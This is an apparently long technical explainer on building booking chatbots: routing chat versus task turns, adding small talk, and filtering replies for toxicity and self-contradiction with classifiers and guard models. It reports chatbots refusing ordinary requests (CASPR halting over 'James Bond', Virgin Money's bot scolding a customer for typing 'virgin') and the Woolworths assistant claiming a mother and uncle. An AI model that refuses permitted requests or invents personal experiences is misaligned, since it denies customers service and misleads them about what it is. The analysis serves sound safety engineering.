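The TACT-trained model classified 98.95% of turns correctly as chat or task, but it made at least one mistake in about a quarter of the dialogues. It got both mode and intent right on 96.41% of turns, and an average dialogue has seven or eight user turns. If errors are independent, the chance of getting every turn in a dialogue right is about 76%, which is consistent with the share of dialogues that contained a mistake. An operator should do this calculation before deciding how much to trust a router described as "99% accurate".

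The comparison with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, favours the smaller model, which was trained on thousands of dialogues like those in the test. The model trained on TACT also did poorly on other data, getting only 34.10% of dialogues entirely right on FusedChat's test, against 60.50% for the model trained on FusedChat. Routers seem to learn the switching patterns in their training data, and none of these datasets records how customers of a live booking service behave.

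Only about 34% of the successful recoveries returned to the user's earlier goal. The others began a new goal in the same mode. Yoon and colleagues argue that this can be just as appropriate, and in their data it often is, because they inserted the small talk between goals. But if Maya made a joke before confirming her table, it would not be appropriate for the assistant to offer her a taxi next. If she accepted the taxi, this would still count as a successful recovery, even though she had no table.

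### Small talk attached to a task reply

A single reply can also combine task and chat, as when an assistant confirms a restaurant booking and adds that the food there is supposed to be wonderful. Sun, Moon and colleagues (2020) studied such replies in a project called ACCENTOR, described in *Adding Chit-Chat to Enhance Task-Oriented Dialogues*. To add remarks to existing task dialogues without having people write them, they generated a very large number of candidates and discarded most of them.

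They generated candidates in two ways. A model either continued the assistant's existing reply, producing a remark to add at the end, or answered the user's message afresh, producing a remark to add at the beginning. Each sentence in a multi-sentence candidate also became a separate candidate. Using GPT-2 and BlenderBot models in several sizes and settings, they generated an average of 175.5 candidates per dialogue. They labelled a small sample themselves and found only about one in ten suitable.

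To decide what "suitable" meant, they wrote a description of the assistant. It may have opinions and preferences, but it is not a person and should not pretend to be one.

| | Appropriate | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | General views on impersonal subjects: "I love penguins." | Strong personal views, or views on sensitive subjects: "The President is an idiot." |
| Preferences | Mild ones: "Their food is good." | Strong dislikes, or preferences about personal matters: "Invite her!" |
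| Physical actions | Hearsay: "I hear it's beautiful." | Acting as if it had a body: "I can drive you there." |
| Experiences | Other people's, or ones a program could have: "I enjoyed reading that novel." | Invented ones: "My roommate used to eat there a lot." |

The list covers more than toxicity and contradiction. The remark about the President is an insult, but the one about the roommate is polite and may not contradict anything earlier in the conversation. It is wrong because the speaker is a chatbot.

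The filter combined a classifier with a set of rules that adjusted the classifier's ranking. The classifier was based on RoBERTa, a language model suited to classifying text, and the team trained it on 1,700 of their own labelled examples. It read the whole dialogue with the candidate marked, so it could judge whether the remark fitted. The rules moved a candidate down if it had odd punctuation or an email sign-off such as "best regards". They did the same if it contained a web address, phone number, time or amount of money, since the generating model had probably made these up. They moved up unusual candidates and those that differed from the assistant's reply and from the other candidates, so that the results weren't all "You're welcome". The team sent the ten highest-ranked candidates for each dialogue to crowd workers.

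The workers labelled 41.4% of these as good, about four times the rate before filtering. They marked most of the bad ones as inappropriate in context, and about 2.6% of all candidates as misleading. A remark was misleading if it added information that a worker could not verify at once, such as a recommendation for a hotel that nobody had mentioned. The workers' judgements varied a good deal, with an agreement score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

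If one candidate in ten was suitable, an average dialogue had about 17 good ones, of which about four reached the workers, so the filter discarded roughly three quarters of the good remarks. That matters little in small talk, where any pleasant remark will do, but a filter that discarded as large a share of booking confirmations would ruin the service.

Human judges then compared original dialogues with versions that included the good remarks. They said the assistant seemed more engaging, interesting, knowledgeable and human in the versions with remarks. On MultiWOZ, 87% to 90% of judgements favoured those versions. The best results came when 20% to 30% of the assistant's replies had a remark attached.

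Dialogues with more small talk were worse, and the team suggests that contradictions may be part of the reason. The workers had judged each remark as if it were the only one in the dialogue, so two remarks could each be acceptable and still contradict each other. In one dialogue, the assistant agrees that the film *Long Shot* is good and two replies later calls it a great comedy. That is only repetitive, but the same procedure could approve both "I love comedies" and "Comedies aren't really my thing". A filter has to compare each new remark with those the user has already received.

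The team also built models that add small talk during a live conversation. One of them, the Arranger, takes a task reply and a chat remark from two separate models and decides whether to put the remark first, put it last, or leave it out. It never alters the task reply, so it tracks the user's wishes exactly as accurately as the task model alone. When the team limited it to adding remarks to at most about 30% of replies, judges found it more engaging than the plain task model in 86% of comparisons. However, the judges were reading transcripts, not using the chatbot to complete a task of their own.

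The Arranger's design also suits an output filter. Because the chat remark and the task reply stay separate, the filter can delete a bad remark and still deliver the confirmation. The filter could reuse ACCENTOR's rules about times and amounts of money to pick out chat remarks for a record check, since a remark containing either one makes a factual claim.

### Olive's mother

In early 2026, Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, broke ACCENTOR's rule about invented experiences. Customers use Olive to track orders and find products, and can also reach it by phone. RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) quotes a customer who gave Olive a date of birth, after which it "started rambling about how its mother was born in the same year". Another user complained of "fake banter" and fake typing sounds.

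Woolworths attributed the incident to a number of responses about birthdays that an employee had written several years earlier to make Olive more personal. The company removed them after the complaints. If so, a filter that checked only newly generated text would not have examined them. The incident had looked like a language model running out of control, and University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) called it a sign of deeper problems with the technology's rollout.

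According to a customer quoted in Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats* (2026), Olive responded to one birth date by saying that its uncle was born that year and was one of the first fuel cells. It then asked for the customer's postcode. The joke isn't insulting, nor is it inconsistent unless Olive has already said that it has no family. But it came in the same message as the postcode request, which the task depends on. A filter that blocked the whole message would have removed both, leaving the caller with nothing to answer.

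### Customer service or companionship

An assistant with a name and a personality may also raise a legal question in California, where *Senate Bill No. 243*, which the governor approved in October 2025, regulates "companion chatbots". The definition, quoted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's commentary *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*, covers systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The law excludes bots "used only for customer service", along with some other business uses.

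A plain booking bot is therefore exempt from the law, most of which took effect on 1 January 2026. Another law firm, Bass, Berry & Sims, reaches the same conclusion in its summary. The word "only" causes difficulty for a bot that both chats and carries out tasks. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warns that the law may cover a shopping assistant if its conversation feels human or seems to build a relationship. It mentions assistants that talk with customers over several sessions and remember their preferences.

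On that reading, Maya's assistant probably falls outside the legal definition. It remarks on the rain while booking a table, and nothing suggests that she returns for its company. This would be less clear if the service gave the assistant a memory and had it ask every Friday how her week had gone. ACCENTOR's judges preferred assistants that seemed more human, so an operator who designs for that preference brings the assistant closer to the definition.

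The bill would also affect the router. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version, operators would need a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. An assistant under that duty would have to recognise such a message even in the middle of a booking, when the expected input is a time or a number of guests.

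## Detecting toxic replies

The system has to check that its reply isn't offensive, whichever way the router sends the message. How well a detector can do this depends on how much of the conversation it reads. For example, "They really are" is an insult only as an answer to Maya's complaint about waiters.

### Word lists

The simplest detector compares a message with a list of forbidden words. It needs almost no computing time, and when it blocks a message, the operator can see which word triggered the block.

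A filter that ignores what a word means in a particular sentence can block harmless messages. A team at the University of Texas at Dallas ran into this problem with CASPR, a chatbot for an Amazon competition. The rules required bots to filter out offensive messages and those on sensitive subjects such as alcohol, finance, law and medicine. Basu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CASPR*, report that users were frustrated when the bot refused to continue after someone mentioned James Bond, because the filter had treated "bond" as a financial term.

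Basu and colleagues changed the filter in three ways to reduce false alarms. They listed harmless phrases that it should ignore, such as "Chinese food". They trained a classifier to recognise factual questions and let all of those through. They also made the filter treat a name as a single unit, so that "James Bond" no longer counted as containing the word "bond". This last change works only if the software recognises the name, and in a test it recognised 63% of film titles and 61% of film actors. Basu and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the changes removed.

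Word lists also miss offensive replies that contain no listed word. *Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) checked offensive replies against a list of 378 bad words, phrases and patterns. The list matched 66.47% of the offensive replies by Reddit users, 39.59% of those by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and only 3.35% of those by DialoGPT (about 6 of 179). DialoGPT's developers had removed conversations with offensive phrases from its training data, so it rarely swore, but it still insulted people. A word list therefore catches the smallest share of offensive replies from chatbots that seem polite on the surface, as most current ones do.

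### Classifiers that read one message

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can take account of how words combine. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained one on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, a tenth of them offensive. They used BERT, a language model that reads a whole sentence at once, and added a layer that outputs "safe" or "offensive". The classifier reached an F1 of 83.4 out of 100 on offensive comments. A simpler model, which averages numerical representations of the words, reached 71.4.

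The team then asked crowd workers for messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. They retrained the classifier on these messages and repeated the process with the new version, collecting 1,000 messages in each of three rounds. For comparison, they collected 3,000 more offensive messages from workers who weren't asked to fool a classifier. The test sets also contained nine safe messages for each offensive one.

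| Test set | Wikipedia comments only | Plus ordinary offensive messages | Plus hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Hard cases | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier's score is zero by design, since every hard case was a message it had passed. Comparing 41.8 with 67.6 is more useful, because it shows that a classifier learns something from hard cases that it doesn't learn from the same number of ordinary examples. Workers succeeded with an average of 4.56 messages out of 5 in the first round, but only 1.6 by the third.

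Retraining also caused more false alarms. On the Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. The share of flags that were wrong almost doubled, from 15% to 29%. An operator who retrains a filter on its failures should test it again on ordinary messages before using it.

Many developers have used Perspective API, a ready-made classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that gives a text a toxicity score. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will shut down after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't offer direct help with moving to another tool. Operators who switch will need to choose a new threshold, because a score of 0.8 from one classifier may not mean the same as 0.8 from another.

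### Why agreement defeats a detector that reads only the reply

A detector given only the reply "Yes, I agree" must score it the same whether the user has just said that the soup was lovely or that all waiters are idiots. At any threshold, the filter will block the reply in both cases or in neither. More training data can't solve this, because the input doesn't include the user's message, which is what distinguishes the two cases.

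Dinan and colleagues give a more serious example, in which someone asks whether to hurt themselves and the reply is "Yes, you should definitely do it!" To measure how much context helps, they had workers write 3,000 offensive replies to continue conversations. They then trained the same types of detector with and without the earlier turns.

| Detector | F1, reply only | F1, reply and conversation |
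|---|---|---|
| Averaged word representations | 37.1 | 23.6 |
| BERT, all text run together | 56.8 | 60.5 |
| BERT, reply marked off from the rest | 59.0 | 66.4 |

The averaging model got worse with more text, probably because the few words of the reply were outweighed by the rest of the conversation. BERT improved, especially when the input showed where the reply began. A detector needs input that separates the reply it is judging from the background. The workers had written these replies to get past classifiers that read single messages, so the test may overstate how much context helps in ordinary conversation.

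### ToxiChat: who agrees with whom

To study agreement directly, Baheti and colleagues built a dataset, ToxiChat, from 2,000 Reddit threads written between May and October 2019. Half the threads were sampled at random, and the other half ended in a comment that a classifier had judged offensive. Some threads came from Reddit as a whole and some from forums known for toxic content. The team had DialoGPT and GPT-3 each write a reply to every thread.

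Five crowd workers labelled each thread. They marked every comment and reply as offensive or safe, and its *stance* towards each earlier comment as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral. An offensive or agreeing label counted if at least two of the five chose it. Individual workers often differed, but on 40 threads their combined labels matched those of a careful in-house annotator well, with an F1 of 0.91 for offence and 0.94 for stance.

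Reddit users agreed with 41.62% of the offensive comments they replied to and 12.89% of the safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suggest that people who dislike an offensive comment tend not to answer it, so most replies come from people who share the view. A chatbot trained on these threads does not learn from the people who stayed silent. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were both almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

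The team also compared chatbots on 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment, this time with two in-house annotators. The chatbots included the 2.7-billion-parameter version of Blender, whose smallest version became LED's reply generator. Blender gave offensive replies 13.6% of the time, compared with 26.0% for DialoGPT, but it agreed with the offensive comment more often (26.0% compared with 21.2%). It often opened with phrases such as "I know right?"

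At least 12.4% of Blender's replies must therefore have agreed with the comment without the annotators calling them offensive. Some may have agreed with a harmless part of the comment, while others may have been toxic under a definition that includes endorsing an offensive statement. Depending on the definition, Blender can look like the safest chatbot in the comparison or the one that most needs a filter.

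Automatic detection proved difficult. The best classifier for offence, a version of DialoGPT that read the whole thread, had an F1 of 0.714. Without some extra training data it scored 0.691, against 0.608 for a BERT model that read one comment at a time. Much of this advantage probably came from DialoGPT's earlier training on Reddit rather than from context, because its lead was larger on first comments (0.737 against 0.598), which have no earlier comment to use, than on replies (0.674 against 0.610). The experiment by Dinan and colleagues is better evidence for the value of context because they changed only the input.

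The best average F1 for stance was 0.528, but this was raised by the score for neutral replies, 0.916. The F1 was only 0.349 for agreement, which an output filter mainly needs to recognise, and 0.319 for disagreement. The offence classifier did worse on chatbot replies than on human ones, with an F1 of 0.673 for GPT-3 and 0.489 for DialoGPT. Baheti and colleagues think this was because the chatbots' replies were often incoherent, which is less of a problem with current models.

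A filter could use one classifier to detect offensive user messages and another to detect agreement, flagging a reply only when both give a positive result. If each classifier catches 80% of its cases and their errors are independent, the filter catches only 64% of replies that agree with offensive messages. A single model that reads the message and the reply together avoids compounding the errors of two classifiers.

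Some later language models do better on the same material. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, asked several to judge 200 ToxiChat items, half of them toxic. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless items and missed 6% of the toxic ones. OLMo-2-7B missed 66% of the toxic ones, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 86% of the harmless ones. Hu scored toxicity but not stance, so these figures don't measure how well the models recognise agreement.

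### Guard models

A *guard model* is a separate language model trained to classify messages or replies under a written policy. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, describes one in detail. If Maya's assistant used it, a check would go like this:

1. The software puts together the guard's instructions, a description of each kind of unsafe content, the conversation so far, and the drafted reply.
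2. The guard writes a short verdict: safe, controversial or unsafe. It also names a category and notes whether the reply refuses the user's request. Insults fall under "Unethical Acts", along with hate speech and harassment.
3. The assistant's software compares the verdict with the operator's settings and either sends the reply or holds it back.

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label marks content that reasonable policies could classify differently. To find training examples, Qwen trained a stricter and a more lenient model and applied the label where the two disagreed. An operator can then treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On one collection of user messages with lenient labels, the largest Qwen3Guard scored an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another with stricter labels, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode.

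A booking assistant could use strict mode for small talk and loose mode during a booking, though Qwen doesn't report testing a switch between modes mid-conversation.

On English replies, Qwen averages an F1 of 83.9 over seven tests, compared with 67.5 for Meta's Llama Guard 4 and 70.7 for the older Llama Guard 3. Qwen's average uses the better-scoring mode for each test, which an operator can't know in advance, but strict mode alone still averages 83.6. The gap is wider on the multilingual test, where Qwen scores 77.6 and Llama Guard 4 scores 53.4.

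Hu measured false alarms and misses separately for several older guards, on six collections of about 200 items each.

| Detector | Wrongly flags harmless items | Misses harmful items |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| Six general-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% |

The training data of WildGuard and Aegis overlaps with some of these tests, which may inflate their scores. ShieldGemma, from Google, covers only four types of harm and misses many items outside them. That might not matter to a restaurant that mainly worries about insults, so an average over all types of harm is a poor basis for its choice of filter.

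*TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guards on another collection and finds the opposite for ShieldGemma, which blocked safe content much more often than it missed unsafe content. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard from OpenAI, missed unsafe content more often than they blocked safe content. The two studies used different material, so both can be right about ShieldGemma. Operators still have to test a guard on their own conversations, because the published error rates may not even show which kind of error will be more common there.

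A developer can also ask a general-purpose model to detect toxic replies, but small changes to the question can alter its behaviour. Hu had models answer with one letter for "flag" and another for "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters on a test of moral judgement, Gemma-2-9B's false alarm rate fell from 26% to 4% and its miss rate rose from 6% to 46%.

### Guards that read the operator's own policy

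The operator writes the policy that gpt-oss-safeguard applies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents two versions, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that reason from this policy before they give a label. The operator can set how much reasoning they do. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that customers can use their own categories, definitions and thresholds. A booking service could therefore write a policy that forbids agreeing with an insult to restaurant staff but allows repeating a customer's complaint in an apology.

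Following several policies at once is still hard for these models. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger version was 46.3% accurate on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. It adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still did better on complex tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for developers who lack such examples and can accept some delay to get labels with explanations. A new booking service would certainly lack examples, but the delay would keep its customers waiting.

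IBM's Granite Guardian also accepts the operator's own criteria. The version released in April 2026, described in IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* (2026), answers yes or no and can write out its reasoning first. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation, *GraniteGuardian*, "yes" means the text meets the criterion, so the operator has to phrase the criterion as a fault. If the criterion were "the reply is polite", the filter would block polite replies and send rude ones. According to IBM, Granite Guardian can also check a tool call for made-up information.

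### How long a check takes

IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* describes speed as a decisive factor for a guard, because users may not tolerate the extra delay. IBM shrank one guard from 8 billion parameters to 5 billion by removing redundant layers.

*RealGuard* (2026) reports that a direct verdict took 29 milliseconds with a 1-billion-parameter guard model, 50 with 3 billion and 68 with 8 billion. In RealGuard's own design, a written explanation added 218 to 245 milliseconds. In a text chat, Maya wouldn't notice 68 milliseconds and might barely notice 300. A 300-millisecond pause is easier to hear in a spoken conversation, so a voice assistant could give the direct verdict first and generate the explanation afterwards for the operator's records.

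### Checking a reply while the model is generating it

Chatbots often display a reply word by word as the model produces it. A guard that needs the complete reply therefore acts too late, unless the software holds the text back. Qwen built a second version of its guard, Stream Qwen3Guard, which first classifies the user's message and then updates its classification of the reply with each new token. It flags a reply only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial, to avoid reacting to a single odd token.

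Training such a guard requires knowing where a reply becomes unsafe. People find this hard to mark token by token, so Qwen automated the labeling. Several language models continued each unsafe reply from every point in it, and the ordinary guard judged the results. If at least 85% of the continuations from a point were unsafe or controversial, another model checked whether the text up to that point was already unsafe on its own. The first token that met both conditions became the boundary, and every token after it was labeled unsafe. Without the second condition, the guard might learn to flag a harmless opening just because language models tend to continue it with unsafe text.

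The streaming version scores about two F1 points lower on average because it classifies text before seeing how a sentence ends. In nearly 86% of 813 labelled replies, its first flag fell in the sentence that human annotators had chosen. It also avoids a lot of repeated processing. To monitor a growing reply with the ordinary guard, Qwen had to resubmit the whole text after every 32 tokens, so the computation required rose steeply with length.

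Frequent checks create more chances for a false alarm. Under the usual scoring rule, which *NExT-Guard* (2026) states explicitly, a reply counts as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. If a guard wrongly flagged one harmless token in a thousand at random, it would flag about 10% of harmless 100-token replies. Requiring two flags in a row would nearly eliminate these false alarms if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because a misleading phrase can affect several neighbouring tokens.

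*Predict, Don't React* (2026) introduces StreamGuard, a guard that forecasts whether the rest of a reply is likely to become harmful, in order to stop it earlier. Its training uses judgements from Qwen3Guard in strict mode, so it may repeat that guard's mistakes.

For a booking assistant, it is usually simpler to check a reply once it is complete. A confirmation is a sentence or two long, so waiting for all of it adds only a fraction of a second. Stopping it halfway could leave Maya with "Your table at Casa Olmo is" on her screen and no idea whether she has a booking.

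### Ordinary words that look offensive

In January 2025, David Birch, a financial technology commentator and customer of the British bank Virgin Money, posted a screenshot of its chatbot. Hogg (2025) reports in *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’* that Birch had asked whether he could merge two Virgin Money savings accounts. The bot replied, "Please don’t use words like that", and warned that it couldn't continue the chat if he used such language.

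The bank apologised, removed the bot and told Birch he could merge his accounts. It described the bot as one of its older ones, already due for improvement. It also said there was "more at work than just single word exception", so the cause may have been more complicated than a forbidden word on a list. Hogg adds that Redi, the bank's newer chatbot, didn't make the same mistake when given Birch's request.

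Here the filter reacted to the customer's message. Applying the same rule to replies might have been worse, since a bank's chatbot can hardly avoid using the bank's name. Other businesses have similar problems with their everyday vocabulary. The sensitive subjects in CASPR's competition would cover a restaurant's wine list, a bank's loans and most of a pharmacist's products.

Some detectors also flag harmless text because it mentions a group of people. In one of Hu's examples, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged a sentence in which someone says that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing.

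Complaints are especially hard to filter, because an angry customer may use rude words and still need an answer. If Maya writes that a waiter called her stupid, the assistant might reply, "I'm sorry that the waiter called you stupid." This reply repeats the insult without insulting Maya, and a filter that blocks it would deny her an apology for the bad service.

Specialist language can also make a guard miss more harmful replies. *ExpGuard* (2026) tests guards on financial, medical and legal text and measures the share of harmful replies they catch when the false-alarm rate is fixed at 1%. At that rate, one version of the older Aegis guard caught 34.0% of harmful replies overall but only 18.1% of the medical ones. To keep false alarms that low, a pharmacy using this guard would have to let most harmful replies through.

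Adapting a guard to its setting can greatly reduce false alarms. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) compares an unadapted model with a calibrated version on messages from the guard's intended domain. The unadapted model wrongly flagged 85 of 238 harmless messages (35.71%), while the calibrated version flagged one (0.42%). It also missed only 6 of 369 violations and took about 22 milliseconds per check. Because the test included so few harmless messages, the calibrated version's true false-alarm rate could still be around 2%.

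In a system that uses delexicalised replies, the operator could also run the toxicity check before the program fills in the names. The detector would then process "Your [drink] is on its way" and would not flag the name "Bloody Mary". The operator can check the names in its own database once, in advance. This wouldn't work for a model that writes the whole reply itself. In that case, the filter would need a list of the operator's product names to treat as single units, as CASPR did with "James Bond".

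### Airbnb's layered checks

Airbnb combines several of these methods in its customer support agent, which can also take actions on a customer's account. The abstract of *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent*, a talk by Airbnb engineer Weiping Peng at QCon San Francisco in November 2026, outlines the design. Fixed rules first clean up the customer's text. Trained classifiers then check the customer's messages and the agent's drafts for harmful content and attempts to manipulate the agent. The system also tracks repeat offenders instead of assessing each message in isolation.

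Before its filters blocked anything, Airbnb used a language model to label real traffic and ran the filters in *shadow mode*, where they record what they would have blocked without changing the conversation. One shadow run showed that a planned configuration would have blocked legitimate customer messages. A bank that had tested its filter this way would probably have noticed that it flagged the bank's own name. The abstract gives no error rates, so it is better evidence for the testing method than for how well the finished system works.

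Word lists are still useful in this design. When Airbnb discovers a new kind of attack, it can respond at once with a list of forbidden patterns, then with new instructions for a language model, and later with a trained classifier. The list will be crude, but Airbnb can change it without retraining a model.

Airbnb also deletes blocked messages from the conversation history so they can't influence later replies. This makes sense for an entirely abusive message, but it is riskier when the customer mixes an insult with a request. Suppose Maya writes, "Those idiots kept us waiting last time, so make it half past seven." If the filter blocks this message, the system deletes the new time along with the insult. Unless the assistant asks her to repeat the request, her booking stays at seven.

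## Detecting contradictions with what was said earlier

A toxicity detector would let through a friendly sentence like "I had the soup at Casa Olmo last week." To catch the contradiction, a filter has to compare the sentence with the assistant's earlier statement that it has never eaten anything.

### Dialogue NLI: comparing two sentences

*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) treats contradiction detection as an NLI problem between two sentences by the same speaker. It counts pairs that can't both be true, such as "I have a dog" and "I do not have a dog", and pairs that the same person would be unlikely to say, such as "i'm a lawyer" and "i'm a doctor". This broad definition makes sense for small talk, because users would find the second kind of pair odd in a chatbot. It is riskier for statements about restaurants, since "Casa Olmo is quiet" and "Casa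 Olmo is popular" may sound unlikely together but both be true.

Training a detector requires many labelled pairs, and the team produced most of the labels by rule. They started with Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which crowd workers played characters described in a few sentences. Other workers reduced each of the 10,832 character sentences to a *triple*, so that "I have a pet dog" became (I, have_pet, dog). Software then attached the same triples to chat messages with matching words. Two sentences counted as entailment if they had the same triple, and as a contradiction if their relations were opposites (liking and disliking cooking), their values excluded each other (short and tall), or a number differed (three sisters and four sisters). This gave 310,110 training pairs.

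The better of two detectors was right on 92.45% of the test pairs whose labels human checkers had confirmed. A detector trained on sentences from image captions was right on only 47.03%, so the training data has to resemble conversation. A detector that read only one sentence of each pair still reached 51.52%, compared with 34.96% for always guessing the most common label. Single sentences evidently contained clues to the label, which a detector can use without comparing the two sentences.

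When the team gave a detector the triples instead of the sentences, its accuracy rose to 99.69%. This is unsurprising, since the labels had been derived from the triples by rules, but it shows that comparing two facts is easy and that most of the errors come from working out which fact a sentence expresses.

Welleck and colleagues then used the detector to lower the rank of candidate replies that contradicted the chatbot's character description. If the detector was fully confident that the top candidate was a contradiction, that candidate fell to tenth place. People held 100 conversations with each version of the chatbot and marked the contradictory replies. Adjusted for how strict or lenient each judge was, the share of contradictory replies fell from 0.25 to 0.16, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.06, so the size of the improvement is quite uncertain.

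An operator could use the same method with a short description of its own assistant. If the description includes "I am a program", "I have never eaten anything" and "I have no relatives", the filter can catch the soup story even in the first message of a conversation. It could also have caught the remark that Olive, the Woolworths assistant, made about its mother, if the check had covered scripted replies.

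The method assumes that every contradiction is between two sentences. Suppose the assistant says that Casa Olmo is closed on Sundays, later mentions that the 14th is a Sunday, and finally offers a table there on the 14th. No two of these sentences conflict, so a detector that compares pairs will miss the contradiction.

### DECODE: the whole conversation or one pair at a time

*I like fish ♠, especially dolphins ♥* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) introduced DECODE, the dataset later used to train LED's predictor. Crowd workers continued existing conversations by one or two messages, the last of which had to contradict something the same speaker had said earlier. They also marked the earlier messages involved in the contradiction. Each worker could write at most 20 examples, which helped keep the dataset varied.

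This produced 17,713 contradictory dialogues. Three other people checked some of them, and for development and testing the team used only the 4,121 on which all three agreed. They added an equal number of ordinary dialogues from the same sources. For a second test, they had workers talk to a range of chatbots and mark any message in which the bot contradicted itself. This set has 764 dialogues, half of which end in a contradiction.

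Nie and colleagues compared two ways of giving a conversation to a classifier. Call the reply to be checked uₙ and the earlier messages u₀ to uₙ₋₁. The classifier *f* outputs the probability *p* that its second input contradicts its first. One design joins all the earlier messages into a single text:

p = f([u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁], uₙ)

The other design compares the reply with each earlier message by the same speaker and keeps the highest score:

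p = max f(uᵢ, uₙ), over every earlier uᵢ by the speaker of uₙ

In Maya's conversation, the pairwise design would compare the soup story with each of the assistant's earlier messages. Suppose the story scores 0.97 against "I have never eaten anything" and below 0.05 against the messages about the booking. The maximum, 0.97, is above the default threshold of 0.5, so the filter flags the reply.

The team tested both designs with RoBERTa, the same type of language model that ACCENTOR used to filter small talk. They trained it either on DECODE alone or on DECODE plus four other NLI datasets, including Dialogue NLI.

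| Test | Training data | Whole history | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written dialogues | All five collections | 97.46% | 94.19% |
| Human-written dialogues | DECODE only | 96.85% | 93.19% |
| Conversations with bots | All five collections | 77.09% | 83.64% |
| Conversations with bots | DECODE only | 70.03% | 84.69% |
| Contradicted messages removed | DECODE only | 34.4% | 78.4% |

The design that reads the whole history does better on human-written dialogues but worse on conversations with bots, which are what a filter has to handle. The last row helps explain why. It shows results on contradictory dialogues from which the team had deleted the earlier messages that the ending contradicted. The correct answer is then always "no contradiction", but the whole-history classifier still reported a contradiction in about two thirds of cases.

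It had apparently learned to recognise the kind of sentence people write when asked to contradict themselves. In DECODE, such sentences appear only at the end of contradictory dialogues, so this shortcut works well on the human-written test, but it fails on chatbots, which contradict themselves by accident and in different words. The pairwise classifier sees only two messages at a time and relies more on an actual conflict between them. It still got more than a fifth of the altered dialogues wrong, so it isn't immune to the shortcut.

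The pairwise design also lets the operator see which earlier message triggered the filter. If the filter blocks the soup story, the operator can check the pair scores and find "I have never eaten anything" at the top. The classifier trained on DECODE identified the contradicted messages with an F1 of 87.5. It got both the verdict and the exact set of earlier messages right 80.86% of the time.

Its main weakness, which Nie and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can't make inferences that depend on what both speakers said. Suppose Maya asks, "Have you ever eaten at Casa Olmo?" and the assistant replies, "No, never." If it later praises the soup there from experience, the detector compares the praise with "No, never", which means nothing without Maya's question. One remedy would be to expand short answers into full sentences before the comparison, much as LED's first module does with questions.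 The detector also ignores Maya's statements, so it would not flag the assistant for asking how many guests are coming after she had already said two.

False alarms become more likely in long conversations, as they do with a guard that checks every token, because one wrong comparison is enough to flag a reply. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pairs and these errors were independent, a reply that follows 20 earlier assistant messages would have an 18% chance of being wrongly flagged.

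### Three wrong flags for every right one

An accuracy of 84.69% on conversations with bots makes detection look more usable than it is, because half of the dialogues in that test end in a contradiction. Nie and colleagues also ran their detectors on every bot message in the complete conversations, where annotators had marked 381 of 8,933 utterances (4.3%) as contradictions. The best detector, which used pairs and DECODE training, had a precision of 23.94% and a recall of 74.28%.

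It therefore caught about 283 of the 381 contradictions. If those 283 were 23.94% of everything it flagged, it flagged about 1,180 messages, and about 900 of them were fine, or about three for every contradiction it caught.

The 4.3% base rate is slightly uncertain because Nie and colleagues don't make clear whether the 8,933 utterances include the human users' messages, which the detector didn't check. If they do, and users and bots wrote about equally many, the base rate among bot messages was closer to 8.5%. The number of wrong flags is the same either way. Some workers also deliberately provoked the bots into contradicting themselves, so contradictions would probably be rarer in ordinary use.

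On the team's threshold-free measure, a randomly chosen contradiction scored higher than a randomly chosen clean message about 87% of the time, which gives an idea of how much a different threshold could help. Because there were more than twenty clean messages for each contradiction, the remaining 13% is enough for false flags to outnumber correct ones.

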